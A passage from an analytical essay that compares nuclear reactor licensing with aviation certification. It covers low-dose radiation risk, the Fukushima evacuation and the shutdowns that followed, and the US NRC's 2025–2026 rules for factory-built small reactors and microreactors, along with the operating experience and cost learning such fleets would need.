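Devanney goes further and argues that almost all releases of radioactive material would do no detectable harm outside the plant. That claim depends on how small doses affect people. Regulators use the linear no-threshold model, in which every additional unit of dose adds the same risk of cancer, however small the dose. Devanney rejects the model because the body can repair radiation damage, especially when the dose arrives slowly.

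Doses are measured in sieverts, a unit that allows for the biological effect of different kinds of radiation. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations most countries follow, assumes a risk of fatal cancer of about 5% per sievert. Suppose an accident gives a million people 10 millisieverts each, about four years of average natural radiation:

1,000,000 × 0.01 sievert × 5% per sievert = 500 deaths

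About 200,000 of those people would die of cancer anyway. Differences in smoking, diet and diagnosis would easily hide another 500 deaths, so "no detectable harm" could mean 500 deaths or none. Devanney's position holds only if the true figure is close to zero.

The evidence that radiation raises cancer risk is clear above about 100 millisieverts and much less clear below. The largest recent study of nuclear workers covered about 310,000 people in France, Britain and the United States, most of whom received small doses over many years. In 2023 its researchers reported that deaths from solid cancers rose with dose, and they found no sign that the risk per unit of dose was smaller at low doses. The French academies of science and medicine had argued in 2005 that the linear model, in which risk is proportional to dose, probably overestimates the risk at low doses.

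Radiation-protection bodies are more careful than Devanney suggests. He objects that the linear model equates 10 sieverts received in a few hours, which would kill a person, with the same dose spread over 50 years. But the ICRP treats radiation sickness separately, as an effect that occurs only above a threshold, and it halves the estimated cancer risk per sievert when the dose is low or received slowly. It regards the linear model as a prudent basis for setting limits. The ICRP and UNSCEAR both advise against predicting deaths by multiplying tiny doses by huge populations, which is how the highest projections of deaths from Chernobyl were made.

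In 2021 the NRC rejected petitions to abandon the model, concluding that the evidence did not justify a change. In May 2025 the president ordered it to reconsider.

The case against long evacuations doesn't depend on this dispute. A British research team led by Philip Thomas accepted the standard risk figures and compared the years of life that relocation saved with its cost. In 2017 it concluded that relocation was unjustified for everyone who left the Fukushima area and for about three-quarters of those moved after Chernobyl. Authorities at Fukushima had to decide without knowing how much more radioactive material would escape, so the finding is a better guide to when people should return than to whether they should leave in the first days. If governments acted on it, the next accident could cost far less.

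### Why a low average may not be enough

A technology that kills ten people every year and one that kills 10,000 once in a thousand years have the same average death toll. Many people would still prefer the first, because the second can destroy a whole community and cause more damage than any company or insurer can pay for. Dutch guidelines for hazardous industrial sites reflect this preference. Under them, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. The limit is once in 100,000 years for an accident that kills ten people, and once in ten million years for one that kills a hundred.

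Averages from two large accidents are also unreliable, because the next one could be much worse. Winds carried most of Fukushima's release out over the Pacific. In late March 2011 the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission prepared a worst-case scenario for the government in which people might have to leave areas up to 250 kilometres away, including Tokyo. A central worry was the fuel in Unit 4's pond, which stayed underwater partly because maintenance had left extra water next to the pond. Downer criticises planners for neglecting such cases. He notes that US evacuation procedures assume small leaks, and that at the time of Fukushima the NRC's fallout models reached only 50 miles.

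People also care whether they chose a risk. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that they accept about a thousand times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those others impose on them. Later researchers questioned the number but confirmed that people judge the two differently. Archer concedes that passengers choose to fly, but points out that the crash of Mandala Airlines Flight 091 in Indonesia in 2005 killed 49 people on the ground. Such victims are a small minority in aviation, but nearly everyone who loses a home after a large nuclear release is a bystander. The people living around Fukushima Daiichi did not even use its electricity, which TEPCO sent to the Tokyo region.

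Nobody chooses to breathe smoke from a coal plant either, so the objection about consent gives little reason to prefer coal to nuclear power. The objection is stronger against a new reactor when cleaner alternatives are available.

Some of the opposition may come from misjudging the risk. *Evolving Public Awareness of Radiation in Post-Disaster Japan* (Takamura, 2026) reports a 2024 survey of 5,257 adults in which Fukushima residents knew more about radiation than people elsewhere in Japan and thought it less dangerous to their health. Better knowledge may have reassured them, but the most worried people may also have left the prefecture. Caixin reports that about 82% of those still displaced live outside it.

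### Grounding one type or closing an industry

After the second 737 MAX crash in 2019, regulators grounded 387 aircraft, little more than 1% of the world's large jets. Airlines kept flying other models, including older 737s, and people kept traveling on them. The grounding and its consequences cost Boeing more than $20 billion, so even in aviation the damage from a crash can extend far beyond the aircraft and the lives lost in it.

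Japan had 54 power reactors in March 2011. Over the next 14 months all of them stopped, including reactors of a different type from those that melted down. Two ran again for about a year, and then the country had no nuclear electricity from September 2013 until August 2015. Fewer than a third of the 54 have returned to service. Trust remains a problem. The president and chairperson of Chubu Electric, which did not run the reactors that melted down, resigned after the company manipulated earthquake data for two reactors it wanted to restart, according to Japan Today's *Chubu Electric Power execs resign over falsified quake safety data*.

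Germany ordered its oldest reactors to shut down within days of the Fukushima accident. Eight of its 17 reactors never restarted, and the last three closed in April 2023. An earlier government had already legislated a phase-out, and Angela Merkel's had extended the deadlines only months before the accident, so Fukushima was not the only reason for the closures. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that replacing the lost output, largely with coal, was causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. If that is roughly right, the added pollution killed about as many people in two years as the Fukushima evacuation did.

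Closing every reactor was a broader response than grounding one type of aircraft, but it made some sense in Japan. The regulators who had let TEPCO run a plant with inadequate tsunami defences also supervised every other Japanese plant, so their failure was a reason to re-examine them all. The flaw in MCAS, by contrast, gave no reason to distrust an Airbus. Japan's regulatory failure was a much weaker reason to close reactors in Germany, which faces no comparable tsunami risk.

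Fukushima did not quite stall nuclear power worldwide, although Archer writes that one accident would. China paused new approvals and then resumed them, France kept its reactors running, and world nuclear output fell by about a tenth between 2010 and 2012, mostly because of Japan. Even so, the shutdowns meant that the industry gained operating experience more slowly, and safer reactors depend on that experience. After an air crash, almost the entire fleet keeps flying, which provides more evidence, including evidence that a correction has worked.

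## Factory-built reactors as an attempt to copy aviation

Developers of small reactors are trying to reduce two of the differences between nuclear power and aviation. They want to build many more copies of each design and make the worst accident at any one reactor much less harmful. A company would make its reactors in a factory, ship them to customers and rely on a single approval of the design. The United States is now rewriting its nuclear rules to allow this.

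### Small modular reactors and microreactors

A small modular reactor, or SMR, usually means one that produces up to 300 megawatts of electricity, about a quarter of an AP1000's output. "Modular" means that factories make large sections of the plant and workers join them on site. A microreactor is smaller, and some designs would fit on a truck with their fuel already inside. US law sets the upper limit for a microreactor at 50 megawatts of electricity, though many designs would produce less than 10. USNIC, an industry group, complains that the term has no widely agreed definition.

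Microreactors resemble aircraft much more closely than the larger SMRs do, because a truck-sized microreactor would leave the factory almost complete. By contrast, Ontario is building the 300-megawatt BWRX-300 reactor in a deep shaft at its Darlington site, which takes years of excavation and concrete work. Factories can make many of the parts, but the plant has to be assembled on site.

### The US rules in December 2026

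Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, directed the NRC to completely revise its regulations. According to the NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, the order required the agency to "establish a process for high-volume licensing of microreactors and modular reactors". It also set deadlines of 18 months or one year for certain licensing decisions.

| Measure | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
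|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14300 | Calls for high-volume licensing and faster decisions | In force since May 2025 |
| Part 53 | Offers an optional licensing route for any type of reactor | Final, in effect since 29 April 2026 |
| Part 57 | Would offer a faster route for microreactors and others of comparable risk | Proposed on 1 May 2026, comments closed on 15 June, not yet final |
| Rule on demonstration reactors | Lets applicants use evidence from reactors that the Department of Energy or the military has authorised | Final, announced on 22 October 2026, with guidance in effect since 23 November |

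The older licensing rules, Parts 50 and 52, evolved around large water-cooled reactors, and developers of other types often had to ask for exemptions. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes the new Part 53 as less prescriptive, meaning applicants have more freedom in how they show that a reactor is safe. They can still choose the older rules. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reports that the NRC finished Part 53 in March 2026, ahead of Congress's deadline of the end of 2027.

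Part 57 would copy aviation more directly. The NRC (2026) says that it would let companies request approval for fleets of identical reactors, and projects that construction permits and operating licences could take 6 to 12 months. To use it, a developer would have to meet two entry limits:

- In an accident severe enough to cover a broad range of foreseeable ones, nobody outside the controlled area may receive more than 1 rem (10 millisieverts) in total.
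- Each reactor may contain no more than 10 tonnes of uranium, thorium and plutonium combined.

By the ICRP's figure of 5% per sievert, a person who received the full 10 millisieverts would have about a one-in-2,000 chance of dying from cancer as a result. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57* emphasises that these limits exclude many reactors from the faster route. Devanney's *Part 57* objects that the first limit counts the total dose and ignores how quickly people receive it. He makes the same objection to the linear no-threshold model.

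The proposal sets no limit on power. X-energy's Xe-100, a gas-cooled reactor, produces 80 megawatts of electricity, too much for a microreactor under the statute. It holds about 1.5 tonnes of uranium, which is well under the proposal's fuel limit, though X-energy would still have to show that the reactor met the dose limit. A large water-cooled reactor, with 80 to 100 tonnes of uranium, would be far over the fuel limit. Fuel mass is an imperfect measure of danger because fission products build up as fuel releases energy, and the Xe-100 gets several times as much energy from each kilogram as an ordinary reactor does.

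Developers would also have to show, for example, that decay heat can escape without pumps and that the chain reaction tends to slow when the power rises.

The October rule is about evidence from tests. The executive order said the NRC should not revisit risks that the Department of Energy or the military had already addressed. The final rule is more cautious. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants still have to meet every NRC requirement and identify any differences between the demonstration and commercial reactors that could affect safety, including site and hazards. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that supports new reactors, had urged the agency to make its independence visible because the rule would need to survive public scrutiny and changes of government.

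### From the factory to the site

*Proposed 10 CFR Part 57*, a presentation by NRC staff (Dickson, Balazik and Kennedy, 2026), describes how the new route would work. Suppose a company has designed a five-megawatt reactor and wants to sell hundreds of them.

1. The company applies for a manufacturing licence. It submits the final design, the range of site conditions that the design can tolerate, and its system for building and inspecting the reactors. The NRC reviews all this once, and opponents get one opportunity to contest it at a hearing.
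2. The factory builds a reactor. If the company also has a licence to possess nuclear fuel, it can load the fuel there, as long as the reactor has features that prevent a chain reaction during storage and transport.
3. A customer files one application for a construction permit and operating licences. It can cover one site, several sites or a large area within which the customer will choose sites later. The NRC treats the approved design as settled and checks that each site is within the permitted range.
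4. The company ships the reactor, and workers connect it to the rest of the plant.
5. The NRC issues an operating licence for that reactor and confirms that it is ready. Workers then remove the features that prevented a chain reaction, and operators start it.

The NRC has been working towards factory fuelling for several years. Morgan Lewis' *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Endorses Alternative Option for Licensing Microreactors* (2023) explains that staff proposed not to count a fuelled reactor as "in operation" while features to prevent a chain reaction were in place. A factory could also test each reactor under the rules for non-power reactors, much as aircraft makers fly every new airliner before delivery. But a reactor becomes radioactive when it runs, so a long test would make it harder to ship.

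Even this route would be much slower than delivering an aircraft. The NRC's *Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking* (2026) records a participant in a public meeting asking what would happen if developers wanted to deploy reactors within days or weeks of an order. An application for many reactors could deal with most questions before the first delivery, but the NRC would still have to make a finding for each reactor.

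### Matching the aircraft certificates

Part 57's manufacturing licence would combine the functions of aviation's type certificate and production certificate. The two systems differ most in how they approve each reactor or aircraft.

| Aviation | Nearest part of proposed Part 57 | How well they correspond |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The design approval in a manufacturing licence | Closely, within the permitted site conditions |
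| Production certificate | The manufacturing controls in the same licence | Closely in form, but no commercial reactor factory has comparable experience |
| Airworthiness certificate | An operating licence and a finding that the reactor is ready | Loosely, because the NRC also has to approve the site and the owner |
| Approved design change | An amendment to the manufacturing licence, which reactor owners can adopt without applying separately | Closely |
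| Acceptance of approvals abroad | None | No counterpart |

Aircraft makers normally complete a design while they build and fly prototypes, but Part 57 requires the final design in the application. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) calls this "wholly impractical" for the first reactor of its kind and wants developers to be allowed to start with a preliminary design. The October rule could help, because a developer could come closest to a flight-test programme by building a demonstration reactor under the Department of Energy, correcting the design and then applying to the NRC.

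Current projects show why a final design matters. At a June 2026 meeting, members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the independent experts who advise the NRC, said that many construction permit applications lack detailed analysis (NRC, *Meeting with Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, 2026). The NRC then has more to examine at the operating-licence stage, when the owner may already have built much of the plant.

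Part 57 would let factories use industry-approved quality programmes instead of following the NRC's own requirements. The agency and industry expect the whole rule to save between $3.76 billion and $11.84 billion. A participant in the May meeting asked how the NRC had concluded that 90% of the savings would come from quality assurance. If that share is right, the biggest saving would come from the part of the system that matters most for making identical machines. Industry programmes may be just as good, but the missing bolts on the Alaska Airlines 737 show that a factory can fail to follow even an approved procedure.

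The executive order also called for the NRC to consider general licences, which cover anyone who meets published conditions. A general licence for reactors would be quite close to an airworthiness certificate, which a new aircraft from an approved factory receives almost automatically. But the NRC concluded that it cannot license a whole reactor this way under the Atomic Energy Act. It proposes a general licence only for some construction work on repeat designs, before any reactor or nuclear material arrives, and the builder would bear the financial risk. Congress would have to change the law before the NRC could fully copy this part of aviation.

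Part 57 would also reduce the role of people at each plant. If a reactor could stay below the 1-rem limit without action by its operators, they would not need individual NRC licences, and the owner could train and designate them. Owners could also propose remote or autonomous operation. The NRC would send inspectors for particular tasks instead of stationing one at the plant. Airlines also train their own staff, but each pilot still holds a government licence.

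### What aircraft approval leaves out

Aviation has no equivalent of site review. *Comments of the Connecticut Department of Energy and Environmental Protection* (2026) supports much of Part 57 but asks the NRC to keep reviewing individual sites, because flooding, geology and the number of people nearby would differ from site to site even if the reactors were identical.

Fuel security has no real counterpart in aviation either, because jet fuel can't be used in a nuclear weapon. Many microreactor designs use uranium enriched to nearly 20%, compared with less than 5% in most reactors today. Enriching this fuel to weapons grade would take less work than starting from the lower level, so it needs protection and careful accounting at the factory, on the truck and at the site. The owner also has to store the used fuel or send it to another site licensed to take it.

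Aircraft makers have an established system for dividing responsibility after delivery. In *Comments of Attorneys General* (2026), the attorneys general of New Mexico, California, seven other states and the District of Columbia object that Part 57 does not explain how a reactor's manufacturer, builder and operator would share liability for an accident.

A US manufacturing licence would not automatically be valid abroad, so developers who expect to sell one design worldwide would still face the separate national reviews that CORDEL wants to reduce. A fuelled reactor would also need transport approval for every country on its route.

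### How long must a fleet run?

By the rule of three, a fleet needs about 30,000 reactor-years without core damage to support a core damage rate below 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, and about 300,000 to support a rate below 10⁻⁵.

| Rate to support | 100 identical reactors | 1,000 identical reactors |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year | 300 years | 30 years |
| 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year | 3,000 years | 300 years |

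Real fleets grow gradually. If a factory delivers *r* reactors a year, and all of them keep running, the fleet's total experience after *t* years is:

Reactor-years = *r* × *t*² ÷ 2

If factories built 100 reactors a year, the fleet would reach 30,000 reactor-years after about 24 years, when it would have about 2,450 reactors. At 607 a year, the pace at which Airbus delivered A320-family jets in 2025, the fleet would reach that total in ten years. Gaining enough operating experience to support a rate of 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year would take 77 years at 100 reactors a year and 31 years at 607.

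A fleet may also meet a target but fail to demonstrate it. If the true rate were exactly 10⁻⁴, there would be only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 reactor-years without core damage. If the rate were ten times lower, the chance would be 74%. Developers who expect to prove a rate of 10⁻⁴ from operating experience therefore need a design considerably safer than that.

The calculation treats all reactor-years as equal, but a young fleet shows little about how reactors perform in old age. In the example with 100 deliveries a year, the average reactor would be 12 years old when the fleet reached its target. A slow form of corrosion like the one in France might still appear later, in every reactor at once.

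The US Navy has the best record with small reactors. It reports more than 7,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, which supports a rate below about one accident per 2,500 reactor-years. Supporting a rate below one per 10,000 would take about four times as much experience, and the Navy's record already covers seven decades and several designs. The Navy can also spend more on training and maintenance than a company that has to sell electricity at a competitive price.

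### Smaller accidents and the level of proof

A regulator can accept more frequent accidents if each does less harm. Suppose it accepts one 1,000-megawatt reactor with a large release once in a million years, and a company offers to replace it with 100 microreactors of 10 megawatts each. If an accident at a microreactor did a thousandth of the harm, each could have one every 100,000 years without raising the average harm:

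100 reactors × 10⁻⁵ per year × 1/1,000 of the harm = 10⁻⁶ per year

The large reactor would have to run for 3 million years to support the original claim with operating experience. The hundred microreactors would need 300,000 reactor-years in total, which would take them 3,000 years. The time needed falls by a factor of 1,000, the same factor by which the harm per accident falls.

Dividing the same output among more reactors shortens the time only if it also makes each accident smaller. Each extra reactor adds operating experience but also another chance of an accident, and the two effects cancel. A larger total fleet also helps, and 10,000 of these microreactors could support the 10⁻⁵ figure in 30 years.

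However, the developer now has to prove that the harm would be that small. Connecticut DEEP points out that a calculated dose depends on assumptions about how the accident develops, how much radioactive material escapes and how the weather spreads it, and that developers have little data for some new fuels. It therefore wants the NRC to keep the 10-tonne limit, which inspectors can check directly. The NRC has asked for comments on replacing that limit with another measure.

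A limit on consequences is still easier to test than a very low accident rate, because the tests don't take thousands of reactor-years. Engineers can heat fuel samples beyond accident temperatures and measure what escapes, and a developer can afford to put a small prototype through severe failures. But the tests have to include the worst accident.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) warns that in some microreactors, a sudden surge in the chain reaction without an emergency shutdown could do much more damage than a loss of cooling. The draft guidance did not clearly call for developers to assess such a surge. The committee was reviewing a broader set of NRC proposals, not Part 57, and supported them overall.

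This happened in January 1961 at SL-1, a very small US Army prototype reactor in Idaho, when a worker pulled the central control rod too far out by hand. The reactor normally produced about 3 megawatts of heat, but for a few milliseconds its power rose to around 20,000 megawatts. The explosion killed all three men on duty. The site was remote and the public received very little radiation, so a reactor can meet a limit on public doses and still be dangerous to its workers.

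### How far factory production has got

US regulators have begun to approve small and advanced reactors, but nobody yet makes commercial power reactors at anything like the rate of aircraft. By June 2026, the advisory committee had reviewed two NuScale designs, two Kairos Power projects, and TerraPower's Natrium reactor in Wyoming, and had just finished reviewing a BWRX-300 for Clinch River, Tennessee. The NRC (2026) has issued its first construction permit for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years, which was its third permit for an advanced reactor in 2026.

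In October, NRC staff completed a safety review of four identical Xe-100 reactors that would supply electricity and steam to a Dow chemical plant in Texas. The NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the commission make the safety findings needed for a construction permit. The review is based on a preliminary design, and the owner will need operating licences before the reactors can run.

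Ontario plans four BWRX-300s and has started building the first. China began building a 125-megawatt reactor, Linglong One, in 2021. Russia has come closest to series production with the RITM-200, which powers its newest icebreakers, with two reactors in each ship.

Orders are harder to count because many announcements are options or statements of intent. Canary Media's *Top US nuclear regulator is rewriting its rules* reports that several microreactor developers plan to use Part 57. In 2025 the data-centre company Equinix preordered 20 microreactors from the California developer Radiant. If Radiant delivered all of them, they would take 1,500 years to accumulate 30,000 reactor-years.

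NuScale had the most advanced US project, and it failed because of cost. A Utah-based group of mostly municipal utilities planned to buy six 77-megawatt reactors. In January 2023 the estimated cost rose from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion, and the expected price of electricity rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour. Too few utilities signed up, and the partners cancelled the project that November. It would have cost about $20,000 per kilowatt, compared with about $16,000 for Vogtle. The NRC had already certified an earlier version of the reactor, so the project did not fail for lack of an approved design.

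An even earlier attempt had much the same problem. In the 1970s a Westinghouse venture, Offshore Power Systems, planned to build large reactors on barges at a factory in Florida and tow them to their sites. In 1982 the NRC granted it a manufacturing licence for eight reactors, but its only customer, a New Jersey utility, had already cancelled its order, and the company never built one.

### Economies of scale against learning

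Engineers often estimate that the cost of a plant rises with the 0.6 power of its size. By that rule, a reactor a tenth as large costs a quarter as much, or 2.5 times as much per kilowatt. Supporters of small reactors expect the savings from building many copies to make up the difference. The table shows roughly how many copies a factory would have to build before the latest one cost no more per kilowatt than a single large reactor.

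| Size compared with a large reactor | First unit's cost per kilowatt | Copies needed if cost falls 20% per doubling | Copies needed if cost falls 8% per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 2.5 times as high | 18 | 2,100 |
| One-hundredth | 6.3 times as high | 300 | More than 4 million |

Wright's 20% figure is for labour in aircraft factories, while the 8% figure comes from reactors built on site. The case for small reactors depends heavily on which figure is closer to what a reactor factory would achieve, and nobody has yet run one long enough to find out.

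Ontario is counting on something near the higher rate. Its government estimated in 2025 that the first reactor at Darlington would cost C$6.1 billion, plus C$1.6 billion for shared systems, and that the whole four-reactor project would cost C$20.9 billion. The other three reactors would therefore average C$4.4 billion each, 28% less than the first, which is about the saving expected if costs fell 20% with each doubling of the number built. If costs fell only 8% per doubling, the saving would be 12%, and the project would cost about C$3 billion more.

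The table may be unfair to small reactors. Studies of past reactors disagree about how much size matters, and a small reactor may not need some of the safety equipment that a large one does. But large reactors should also become cheaper if companies build the same design repeatedly.

Another advantage of small reactors, which the calculation leaves out, is that a company can finish and test its first microreactor before it starts the tenth. It can then correct mistakes while they are still cheap to fix, which the builders of the first six AP1000s could not do. This is the best reason to expect manufacturers to learn faster than the nuclear industry has so far.

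Learning will be slower if developers divide the market among too many designs. The NEA counted 127 small reactor designs in 2025, and the aircraft model works only if most of them fail to win orders. If customers ordered 1,000 reactors of one design and costs fell 20% each time the number built doubled, the last would cost 11% as much as the first. If they split the order equally among 20 designs, the last of each would cost 28% as much. Each design would also have only 50 reactors providing operating experience, so it would take 600 years to support a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴.

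### Relaxing the rules before the record exists

The attorneys general object that Part 57 would let each applicant choose its own definitions, quality programme and design standards. They argue that the NRC would be leaving its central job to the industry, for designs that are "largely untested and experimental". They also oppose exempting many of these projects from detailed environmental review. Some of the freedom is hard to avoid, because a standard for water pipes doesn't apply to a reactor without them. But this freedom works against standardisation and makes one developer's safety record harder to apply to another's reactor.

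The advisory committee is more supportive, but it has a similar concern about first units. Its vice-chairman, Dave Petti, told the commission about a developer that wanted to depart from accepted design criteria for its technology without any operating experience. He objected to doing this with a first-of-a-kind design, but not with a proven one. The committee's chairman, Gregory Halnon, said some developers seemed to be changing the criteria to fit their designs. NRC staff disagreed with the committee about Petti's case, and the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said such changes might sometimes be appropriate.

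Petti's distinction resembles aviation practice, where a good service record can justify a less detailed analysis of a similar system. The NRC applies the same distinction in a separate proposal that would simplify quality assurance only for repeat plants whose safety equipment has not changed. Part 57 would relax many requirements from the first unit onwards, on the grounds that an accident would do little harm. That is reasonable if the dose calculation is right, but engineers have the least evidence for that calculation with the first few reactors.

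Connecticut DEEP asks the NRC to gain experience with low-risk reactors before it reduces oversight further or extends the approach to riskier ones. It also says the NRC was working on more than 20 rule changes at once, too many for states to examine properly. The advisory committee warned that the speed and scope of the wider changes could introduce contradictions.

The committee will review less in future. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the NRC announced a rule to focus the committee's reviews on new designs and other significant safety issues. Halnon supported the change. Under Part 57 as proposed, the committee would review each application for a manufacturing licence once, and a design flaw it missed could be repeated in every reactor the factory built.
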